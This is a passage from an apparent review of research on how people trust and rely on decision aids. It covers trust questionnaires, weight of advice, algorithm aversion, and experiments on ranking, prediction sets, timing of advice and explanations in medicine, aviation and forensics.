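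Factors other than trust also affect whether people rely on a decision aid. A pilot may trust a route planner but have no time to set it up, and a nurse may doubt a risk score but follow it because she is even less sure of her own judgement. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Researchers who infer trust from people's actions can't then use that trust to explain the same actions.

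People can trust an aid more or less than its abilities warrant. Lee and See use "calibration" for how closely trust matches what the aid can do, and "resolution" for how sharply trust distinguishes between better and worse performance. If a radiologist rates their trust in every program 5 out of 7, whether the program is right in 70% or 95% of cases, that trust has poor resolution.

### Ratings, choices and glances

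The most cited trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues that appeared as a journal article in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive".

The questionnaire has known weaknesses. According to the expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the questionnaire's developers tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Gutzwiller and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the form skews answers towards the positive end. A score above the midpoint is therefore poor evidence that people trust a system too much. It is safer to compare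 groups who fill in the same form.

For yes-or-no decisions, the two switching rates measure reliance better than overall agreement does. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a dispatcher expects a delay of 40 minutes, the aid predicts 70, and the dispatcher settles on 50, the weight is the 10-minute shift divided by the 30-minute gap, or 0.33. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it scores 1. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the aid had predicted 42 and the dispatcher had still ended up at 50 after thinking again, the weight would be 5. An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice or that half the people ignored it and half adopted it.

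Whether a weight is too high depends on how accurate the two sources are. If their errors are independent and neither source is consistently too high or too low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + aid's error variance)

If the dispatcher's errors have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and the aid's have one of 10, the best weight for the aid's advice is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. A dispatcher who gives the advice a weight of 0.33 is using it too little, regardless of how much trust they report on a questionnaire.

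Eye trackers and logs show which evidence people looked at, and researchers often take less checking as a sign of more trust. But some students in the life-support experiment opened every reading they needed and still missed what it showed. Interviews can reveal why people made a decision, although the endoscopists who rejected good advice often gave little explanation.

### Low ratings for advice that people accept

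Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, collected both ratings and choices for the same advice. Their pilot study included 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short, invented patient cases with recommendations from a language model, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after responding.

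Wrong recommendations scored 0.77 points lower than correct ones on the seven-point scale, yet participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones (50%). They failed to accept 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%), including 26 cases in which time ran out. Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with the 48% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

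The nurses' trust ratings are more consistent with their choices than they first appear. In the researchers' statistical model, trust ratings on cases that nurses found easy averaged about 4.8 for correct advice and 4.0 for wrong advice. Four is the midpoint of the scale, and people who are unsure about a recommendation might well accept it half the time. The problem was that nurses distinguished poorly between correct and wrong advice, rating their trust less than a point lower when the advice was wrong. The analysis also compared averages, so it does not show that individual nurses accepted recommendations they distrusted.

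The 50% figure is weak evidence about hospital wards, because few hospitals would keep an aid that was wrong in more than half of all cases, and nurses do not ordinarily make all the diagnoses the task required.

### Trust against self-confidence

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied how people's trust in automation changes as they use it. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

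Operators tended to take over when they were confident in themselves and trusted the controller little, and to leave it running when the reverse was true. Operators with the same trust in the controller could thus make opposite choices, depending on their self-confidence. A model that combined ratings of trust and self-confidence over time with each operator's general bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers.

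Faults reduced trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the effect of a temporary fault as largest at once and then fading exponentially:

remaining effect = initial drop × e^(−n/τ)

Here n is the number of trials since the fault and τ is a constant that sets how slowly trust recovers. If a fault lowers trust by two points and τ is three trials, 0.7 points of the loss remain after three trials and 0.3 after six. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. The predictability of a fault matters as much as its size. In a related experiment by Bonnie Muir and Moray, a small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one.

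In one series of cases in the nurse study, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 when the aid gave its first wrong recommendation after four correct ones. Participants gave the lower rating before they learned of the error, so they were reacting to advice that looked implausible. The loss of trust after the early failure in the life-support experiment is better evidence that seeing an aid fail lowers trust, because those students had seen the aid go wrong.

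Distrust can also sustain itself. An operator who stops using an automatic controller no longer sees how it performs, and so has no reason to regain trust if it improves. Lee and See think this may be why two people with nearly the same initial trust can end up with one using the automation all the time and the other never using it. This problem is less serious with an aid that only displays advice, because people can see whether the advice was right even if they ignored it.

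Researchers have not agreed on the order in which trust develops. Muir and Moray found that it rested first on faith and only later on experience of the system. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

### Aversion and appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, including mistakes, before choosing whether to bet on it or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

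Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The two results are compatible, since Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may think well of algorithms at first and then judge them harshly for visible errors. The tasks also differed, and adjusting an estimate commits a person to less than choosing one forecaster over another.

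Experts sometimes rely on aids less than non-experts do, and sometimes more. In Logg's work, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it carried an AI label, but the label did not protect them from wrong advice. In an older comparison that Lee and See cite, students were more self-confident than pilots and less inclined to hand tasks to automation, apparently because the pilots were more used to it. Skill at the task may make people discount an aid, while familiarity with automation may make them more willing to use it, and many professionals have both.

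People can also be averse to automated aids without saying so. Lee and See cite work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were more likely to leave the automated ones unused.

### Whether experience corrects deference

Doctors who defer too much at first might learn from the results to defer less. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two online experiments with physicians, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

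| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 51.0 | 47.2 |
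| Correct judgement for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the AI's labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of those patients should have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who compared recoveries under each label without tracking who had received the drug would have thought the results confirmed the labels. If the physicians had not deferred to the AI and had treated the "less sensitive" patients as often as the "highly sensitive" ones, about five more of those 30 patients would have recovered.

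This can't be the whole explanation, because the labels still swayed physicians in the second experiment, where the drug had no effect on recovery. Physicians may have paid most attention to patients who took the drug and got better, who made up about 55% of the "highly sensitive" group and 26% of the "less sensitive" group. Trying the drug more often did not correct their judgements. Physicians who gave it to more of the "less sensitive" patients judged it more effective for them, which made their judgements less accurate when the drug was useless.

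Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease and could assume that somebody had validated the system. Their effectiveness judgements are harder to justify, because they had watched the recoveries themselves. No group received labels from a human expert, so the experiments do not show that an AI label is especially persuasive.

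Experience is therefore a weak safeguard when the advice determines which results people see. The first experiment averaged about 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other. With groups that small, chance alone would make the recovery rates differ by more than 14 percentage points about a third of the time, so even someone who kept perfect records would have struggled to tell that the label was worthless. A hospital that pools records from many doctors has a much better chance of finding this out. Experience did help the students in the life-support experiment, where the early failure was unmistakable.

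### Specialists at work

In the 1980s Shoshana Zuboff observed paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers. One operator told her that he used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy at a distance from them. A questionnaire would have recorded low trust, but the interview also suggests that his trust was low because computerisation had removed the evidence he used to check how the plant was running.

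Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the results in their final judgements, and they put effort into working out how the tool's findings related to their own. Those in the other two departments did not make this effort and did not use the results in their decisions.

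Specialists also respond to recommendations in ways other than accepting or rejecting them outright. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) in which intensive care clinicians adopted parts of a treatment recommendation, rejected other parts or delayed acting. However, observers in a hospital seldom know the right answer at the time, so they can more easily describe how specialists question an aid than judge whether the questioning improves decisions.

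### What a trust score can predict

Trust scores poorly predict which people in a group will follow an aid. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between people's stated trust and their use of automation or agreement with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences between people in use or agreement.

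Lee's model accounted for more than 60% because it followed the same operators over time and included their self-confidence and general bias. Two people who trust an aid equally may rate their trust 5 and 6, but a fall from 6 to 3 in one person's ratings probably reflects a real loss of trust. Patton's table even includes three slightly negative correlations from an experiment by Lee and Moray. A hospital could therefore use repeated ratings of trust and self-confidence to tell when a doctor is about to stop using an aid, but a single survey of all its doctors would not identify the ones who defer too much.

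When an aid improves, trust ratings also rise faster than use does. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Trust may predict checking somewhat better than it predicts use. Their average correlation between trust and looking at the automation was −0.31, but it comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants.

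In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, the physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability did not predict how far they followed its labels. After 60 patients whose recoveries contradicted the labels, the average rating was still 3.65 out of 5.

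## Experiments on how many options are shown, in what order and when

Designers of a decision aid can choose how many options it shows, whether to rank them, and whether to show them before or after the person has thought about the case, but they have little control over how much a doctor or pilot trusts the aid. Experiments that vary the number, order and timing of options suggest that each can change the result, although many of the experiments were small.

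### Organising information or proposing a decision

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to attack it. They compared four types of support, which were right either 80% or 60% of the time. The table follows the account in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007).

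| Type of support | What the operator saw | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with details such as the distance between them | Improved | No significant loss |
| Full ranked list | All possible pairings in order of priority | Improved more | Fell sharply |
| Shortlist | The top three pairings | Improved more again | Fell sharply |
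| Single recommendation | The best pairing | Improved most | Fell sharply |

Both the information display and the full ranked list offered every pairing, but only the ranked list badly misled people when it was wrong. Participants apparently treated the first entry much like a recommendation. But the order may not be the only cause. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that an information display keeps the raw data in view, whereas aids that propose decisions may not. They also suggest that people given a ranking stop judging for themselves how good each option is.

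Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in 1990 with an air-defence task. A wrong recommendation did more harm than wrong information about a target's status. In a later experiment, 17 participants reassigned reconnaissance aircraft with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Wrong advice did less harm when the display also showed the context behind the recommendation.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers should automate decisions only to a moderate degree unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The accuracy results alone do not justify such a strict rule. Suppose that, compared with an information display, a recommendation raises accuracy by 5 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 points when it is wrong. Recommendations would then raise average accuracy by 1 point if the aid is right 80% of the time, and lower it by 3 points if the aid is right 60% of the time.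 Correct recommendations also made participants faster, which matters in a battle. The argument for the information display is stronger when a wrong decision does much more harm than a right one does good, as with an attack on the wrong unit.

Wrong advice did more harm with the 80%-accurate aid than with the 60%-accurate aid, probably because people had less reason to doubt the more accurate one. But the 80%-accurate aid was wrong half as often, so its errors would do more harm in total only if each did more than twice as much harm.

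### One plan, four or eight

Showing a single recommendation slowed decisions in a US Air Force experiment. Twelve employees at an air base had 30 seconds to choose which of eight vehicles to send on each task. Each option was scored on quality, time, fuel use and risk of detection. A software agent ranked the eight, and a chart plotted the top one, the top four or all eight. Participants always saw the agent's first choice named on the screen, and they could look up any vehicle's figures by moving the mouse over it.

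Participants decided fastest with four options on the chart and slowest with one. When they saw only one, they kept looking up the others and rated their workload higher. Overall, they chose the agent's favourite in only 35% of tasks, so naming a favourite did not make them defer much either. They could see the alternatives by moving the mouse, whereas the pilots in the flight-planning experiment had to work out alternatives themselves.

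Eight options were not clearly better than four. When the agent considered all four criteria, participants' choices led to the enemy detecting vehicles more often with eight options than with one or four. When the agent ignored the risk of detection, participants scored lower with one option than with four, a barely significant difference (p = 0.05). Seven of the twelve participants preferred seeing four options, and four participants preferred eight. These comparisons are weak evidence because only twelve people took part and a random draw decided whether the enemy detected a vehicle.

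Which four options an aid shows may also matter. The four with the highest quality scores may all be slow or risky, while showing the best option on each criterion would let the person see what they have to give up. An earlier experiment with the same software compared these two selections and found no clear difference, although both did better than showing a single option.

*A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays* (St. John, Manes and Osga, 2002) describes a display to help officers compare plans for intercepting an unknown aircraft. It would score each available interceptor on the factors that matter, mark the top-ranked one and point out secondary problems with each. It would also show what the algorithm leaves out, such as a pilot's experience, and warn when conditions differ from those the algorithm was built for. Officers could then glance at the ranking in ordinary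 cases and examine the data in doubtful ones. The researchers based the design on interviews with four specialists and analysed its costs and benefits, but did not measure whether officers chose better with it.

A longer list is more likely to include the right answer. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a review of older programs that suggest diagnoses, includes one study in which the right diagnosis came first in 28% of cases and somewhere in the top ten in 68%. In the 40% of cases where the right diagnosis ranked second to tenth, the longer list would have helped only a doctor who could recognise it.

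### The pull of first place

People choose the first item on a ranked list more often than the others, but this doesn't prove that its position influences them, because a good ranking puts the best option first. Researchers have to move the same option up and down the list:

effect of position = how often people choose an option listed first − how often they choose the same option listed lower

A change to the question-and-answer website Stack Exchange in August 2009 came close to an experiment on order. The site stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. This effect grew with the number of answers. An earlier study of the same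 change, which apparently combined all the data, had found no significant effect. The users were not experts with a duty to examine every answer.

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer searches a database and returns a list of similar prints, with the most likely match first. A fingerprint examiner must then compare each one with the print from the scene. Researchers inserted 3,680 manipulated lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Each list had 15 candidates, and when the researchers included the true match, they placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

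The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or failed to reach a conclusion, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. They were also more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top. This is the best evidence that order influences experts, because the prints stayed the same and the examiners were doing their real job.

The researchers also changed the similarity scores next to the prints, but this had no effect on the examiners. If examiners had been deferring to the computer's confidence, the scores should have affected them too. A more likely explanation is that they had learned from experience to expect matches at the top, so they looked less carefully further down. On ordinary lists, that habit saves a lot of work. Suppose each list has 15 prints, and the true match comes first in 90% of the lists that contain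 it and is otherwise equally likely to be in any other position. An examiner who goes down the list and stops at the match will make 1.75 comparisons on average. If the software shuffled the list to keep examiners from favoring the first print, the average would rise to 8.

Diagnosis lists for doctors are harder to study because the doctor's own ideas can affect what the program suggests. In one study of a diagnostic aid, clinicians who were already considering the right diagnosis were more likely to get the program to display it prominently. Comparing final diagnoses with list positions would therefore overstate the list's influence. The clinicians stuck closely to their initial diagnoses, and whether they changed them was related to whether the right diagnosis appeared in the program's top ten.

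A randomised trial in Japan, reported in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, avoided this problem by giving doctors fixed lists. Doctors read 16 written cases and had up to two minutes to write down up to three diagnoses for each. Half of them also saw an AI system's ten most likely diagnoses. The list did not make them significantly more accurate, but *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a further analysis of the trial, found that doctors who saw it named the AI's diagnoses more often. Senior doctors and those who did not trust AI were more reluctant to adopt them. The AI was right in only half of the cases, so agreeing with it more often had limited value. The trial did not vary the order of the lists, so it measures the influence of the list as a whole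 and not of first place.

### Sets that probably contain the answer

Unlike a top-ten list, a list built with a statistical method called conformal prediction comes with a guarantee about how often it will contain the right answer. Designers run a classifier on cases with known answers and record how plausible it rated the right answer in each. They choose a cut-off that about 95% of the right answers pass. For a new case, the aid shows every option that passes the cut-off. As long as the new cases resemble the earlier ones, about 95% of these "prediction sets" will contain the right answer. The sets vary in size, and may contain one diagnosis for an easy scan and five for a difficult one.

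Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues proposed, in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), that the expert should have to choose from the set. The expert's accuracy is then

accuracy = chance that the set contains the right answer × chance of choosing it when it does

Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. If 95% of the sets contain the right diagnosis and the doctor picks it from 92% of those sets, the doctor is right 0.95 × 0.92, or 87.4%, of the time. To do better than alone, the doctor has to pick correctly from more than 84.2% of the sets that contain the right diagnosis.

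A higher guarantee is not always better, because it makes the sets larger. If 99% of the sets contain the right answer but the doctor picks it from those sets only 85% of the time, the doctor's overall accuracy is 84.2%. If smaller sets contain the right answer 90% of the time and the doctor picks it from those sets 94% of the time, accuracy is 84.6%. Straitouri and colleagues therefore search for the guarantee that makes the expert most accurate.

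When the set leaves out the right answer, an expert who has to choose from it is certain to be wrong. That happens in 5% of cases in the example, but the 95% is an average, and the failures may be concentrated in the cases where errors do the most harm. If one patient in ten has an unusual condition, and the sets contain the right answer for only 59% of these patients but 99% of the rest, the average is still 95%. No doctor who has to choose from those sets could diagnose more than 59% of the unusual patients correctly.

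Letting the doctor choose an answer outside the set could help when the right answer is missing, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that the doctor would then need to know when to trust the set. If the doctor finds the right answer in 40% of the cases in which the set omits it, accuracy rises by 2 points. That gain disappears if the doctor also rejects the right answer in more than 2.3% of the cases in which they would otherwise have picked it from the set.

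Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in a large experiment and found that people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could also choose options outside it. The participants were lay people classifying images, though, and experts may be better at noticing when the correct answer is missing from the set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) points out that the experiment compared only these two rules, and reports its own evidence that people can use such sets effectively.

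A list that omits the right answer can do very little harm if people remain free to think of others. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, participants wrote down possible diagnoses for a case after receiving a checklist that included the right diagnosis, a checklist that omitted it, or only a prompt to think of alternatives. Their lists contained the right diagnosis in 89% of cases with the complete checklist, 66% with the incomplete one and 69% with only the prompt. The incomplete checklist therefore lowered this rate by at most a few percentage points, while the complete one raised it by 20. However, checklists do not rule anything out, and a doctor may search less after being told that a set of diagnoses has a 95% chance of containing the answer.

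Deliberately leaving a plausible answer out of the set can also raise an expert's average accuracy, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* looks for the sets that maximise it. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of disease A, 30% of B and 20% of C. The doctor always recognises C but, when A and B are both in the set, tells them apart only 60% of the time. With all three in the set, the doctor is right 68% of the time. With only A and C, the doctor is right 70% of the time, but every patient with B gets the wrong diagnosis, which no hospital should accept if B is dangerous and treatable.

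The doctor might take such risks into account if the aid showed how likely each disease is, but a prediction set shows only which diseases remain. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is therefore not well defined. Two doctors who see the same three diagnoses could reasonably choose differently if one assumes all three are about equally likely and the other relies on their own estimate of how likely each one is.

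In later work, Straitouri, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues narrowed choices of action instead of diagnoses. Participants played a game about containing wildfires, and at each step they could choose only from the actions that an AI agent had left open. They did much better than people who played alone and slightly better than the agent alone, so the pair achieved complementarity, which few aids do. They may have succeeded partly because a player who is offered a poor set of actions at one step can make up for it at the next.

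### Letting people set the priorities

An aid can order the same options differently depending on the goals it is set to optimize. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let people change those goals during a mission. Thirty participants, mostly students, each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. An automated planner proposed schedules, which the participant could accept, change or reject.

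One group had a planner with fixed priorities. A second could select one of five priorities at a time, such as covering more ground, tracking targets or saving fuel. A third could select any combination. In most cases a selected priority had a weight of 1 and an unselected one 0.05. Suppose plan A scores 80 for coverage and 20 for tracking, while plan B scores 50 and 60. Plan A has the higher weighted total, 81 to 53, if the operator selects only coverage, but plan B leads by 110 to 100 if the operator selects both.

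The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed. Participants who could combine priorities seemed more aware of the situation. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than those who could select only one priority (p = 0.013), and perhaps more accurately than those with the fixed planner (p = 0.057). They were also better than the fixed-planner group at correcting a target's label when new intelligence arrived (p = 0.003).

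These p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the overall tests treat the 60 results as independent even though each participant completed two missions. Thinking about priorities may well help people follow a mission, but the tests found no improvement in how well they carried it out.

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that shows why performance can be hard to judge here. Six participants were told to plan missions that maximised the value of the targets and minimised mission time. A version of the tool without adjustable weights produced the best plans by those two criteria, but participants preferred the version that gave them the most control. They said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as risk. A commander who cared about risk might therefore have preferred their plans despite the lower scores.

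### Judging before or after the advice

An aid can also show its recommendation only after the person has made a judgement. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China. They read about classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded an answer before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the 12 recommendations were deliberately misleading.

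When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high for those who had judged first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When it was correct, their odds were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13). The second difference was not significant, but the interval is wide enough that judging first may have made people noticeably less willing to accept good advice.

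Whether that possible drawback matters depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice first are right 80% of the time when it is correct and 30% when it is misleading. If Yan's two odds ratios are accurate, judging before seeing the advice would change these figures to about 77% and 45%. Judging first would then raise average accuracy only if more than about 18% of the advice were misleading. In Yan's experiment, 50% was misleading.

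Experienced doctors may need suggestions early for a different reason. General practitioners often think of a few possible diagnoses as soon as they hear the patient's complaint, and they may never properly consider a disease that does not occur to them then. In an experiment with simulated patients, a list of possible diagnoses improved the doctors' accuracy if they saw it before they began asking questions, but not significantly if they saw it after reaching their own diagnosis.

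This is consistent with Yan's result because the two aids did different things. The trainee teachers saw a recommendation with a persuasive reason, which could replace their own reading of the situation, whereas the doctors saw many possibilities and still had to find out which was right. A later prototype for general practice followed the same principle. It grouped diagnoses by how common they are and, when the list first appeared, ordered them randomly within each group. The doctor could see which diseases were common without the program singling out one diagnosis before there was any evidence.

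### Commenting on a plan or helping to form one

A critiquing system also lets the person go first. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues (1999) built one for blood-bank technologists, who work out which antibodies in a patient's blood might react to a transfusion. The technologist solved the case on screen, marking the antibodies that the test results ruled out, and the system displayed a warning when a step conflicted with the evidence or the technologist skipped a standard check.

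Technologists who received these objections made fewer mistakes than those who used the same software with the critiques switched off. The critiques did not appear to do harm even on a case that the system's knowledge did not fully cover, probably because the technologists had already worked through the evidence and could judge whether an objection made sense. However, if the system misses a mistake, the person may take the lack of an objection as approval, which is an omission error. Critiquing also requires a domain in which people work in steps that a computer can track.

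Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for a way to help pilots before they have a plan to criticise. When an airport closes or a passenger falls ill, the crew may have to divert, and a conventional aid would recommend an airport. Zhang's alternative supports the pilots' reasoning throughout the flight, for instance by drawing attention to a change that makes a nearby airport less suitable. The pilots can use this information for whatever they are trying to work out at the time.

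In a comparison involving professional pilots, this continuous support encouraged them to think about matters that the system did not cover. They also decided faster when they had both the continuous support and recommendations. Zhang concludes that recommendations can be useful but should come late in the process, once the pilot has formed a view of the situation to judge them against. Klein's model supports this order because it places recognition before the choice of action.

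Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, explored a similar approach for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they used different displays to plan treatment for complex cases. Some displays recommended a plan, while others highlighted unusual features of the case or showed what other doctors had done. In one, the physician chose a plan and the aid estimated the patient's risk of needing a further drug, something like a critique.

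Some displays helped the physicians resolve contradictions in the evidence, while others made them consider alternatives or led them to prefer a particular plan. The researchers could not score the decisions as right or wrong, because even specialists disagree about when to give fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. The physicians valued information that was new to them and relevant to the question they were working on, so the same display could help them at one point in a case and hinder them at another.

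## Experiments on explanations, confidence displays and forced checks

Besides choosing which options an aid shows and when, designers can add reasons, background information or a confidence figure to its advice, or make users stop and think before accepting it. Employers can train users, hold them accountable for their decisions or pay them for accuracy. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on members of the public, who are easier to recruit than doctors or pilots, so it is often uncertain how well the results apply to experts.

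### What explanations add

Designers add explanations to an aid's advice in the hope that people will notice faulty reasoning and reject advice based on it. A program that assesses loan applications could list the facts that counted most for or against an applicant, show similar past applicants, or state what would have to change to alter its recommendation. Researchers call these feature-attribution, example-based and counterfactual explanations, and call AI that provides them explainable AI, or XAI.

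Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of tasks with a fixed set of answers. People who received advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants), but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the AI's output without an explanation (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains are about 5 points and 1 point, so nearly all the benefit came from the advice itself.

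Even the small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk, for instance because of unclear randomisation or selective reporting. None of the three kinds of explanation was clearly better than the others.

Haag measured overall accuracy, which cannot show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. If an explanation only makes people accept more advice, their scores will rise when the aid is better than they are and fall when it is worse. In one of the pooled articles, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people judging reviews and answering law-school questions accepted the AI's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was accurate.

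Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. They asked 200 members of the public whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI system gave an answer for each car, and about half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced it. They made the AI wrong half the time. On average, participants corrected 0.6 mistakes by switching to the AI's answer and gave up 1.0 correct answers.

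Participants who found the AI more transparent did both of these things more often, and the two associations were about equally strong. Feeling that they understood the AI evidently did not help them recognise its mistakes. Participants who considered the AI more competent, or more responsible for the outcome, also gave up more correct answers.

However, the researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not the feeling of transparency. Participants rated the AI after finishing the task, and some may have called it transparent because they had followed it. The correlation between receiving explanations and giving up correct answers was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The experiment suggests how explanations might lead people to give up correct answers, but it is weak evidence that these explanations did.

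Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much effort as solving the problem. They asked online participants which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

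In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the route made no notable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, where following a highlighted line was much easier than finding the way out, highlighting reduced over-reliance. Later experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check, for example by writing the route out as a list of directions, and found that explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the effort of a check counted as 2 and its benefit as 1.6. An explanation that halved the effort would make the check worthwhile.

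The condition probably holds for experts too, but few explanations they see are as easy to check as a highlighted maze route that crosses a wall. A heat map can show which part of a scan influenced a program, but the radiologist still has to decide whether that part contains a tumour. When a blood-bank technologist sees which test result contradicts a conclusion, checking the conclusion is more like checking the maze route.

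### Showing what the recommendation depends on

An explanation describes how an algorithm used its data, while a contextual display shows whether conditions justify trusting the data and the algorithm. In the flight-planning experiment, such a display could have shown pilots how old the forecast was and how fast the storm cells on either side of the suggested route were growing.

*Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* reports the best test of this idea, an experiment on reassigning reconnaissance aircraft. A contextual display showed the mission factors that affected how reliable the recommendations were. The researchers measured how much of the area the aircraft covered and how long replanning took, at low and high workload. Correct recommendations improved coverage compared with planning by hand, and when the recommendations were wrong, the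 display recovered part of the loss.

The study had only 17 participants, so the size of that recovery is uncertain. The display also gives people more to read when they may have little time. More fundamentally, designers can show only the factors they know to be important. Displaying a forecast's age would help a pilot whose forecast is old, but it would not help in a failure that nobody had anticipated, which is where brittleness does the most harm.

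### Confidence figures

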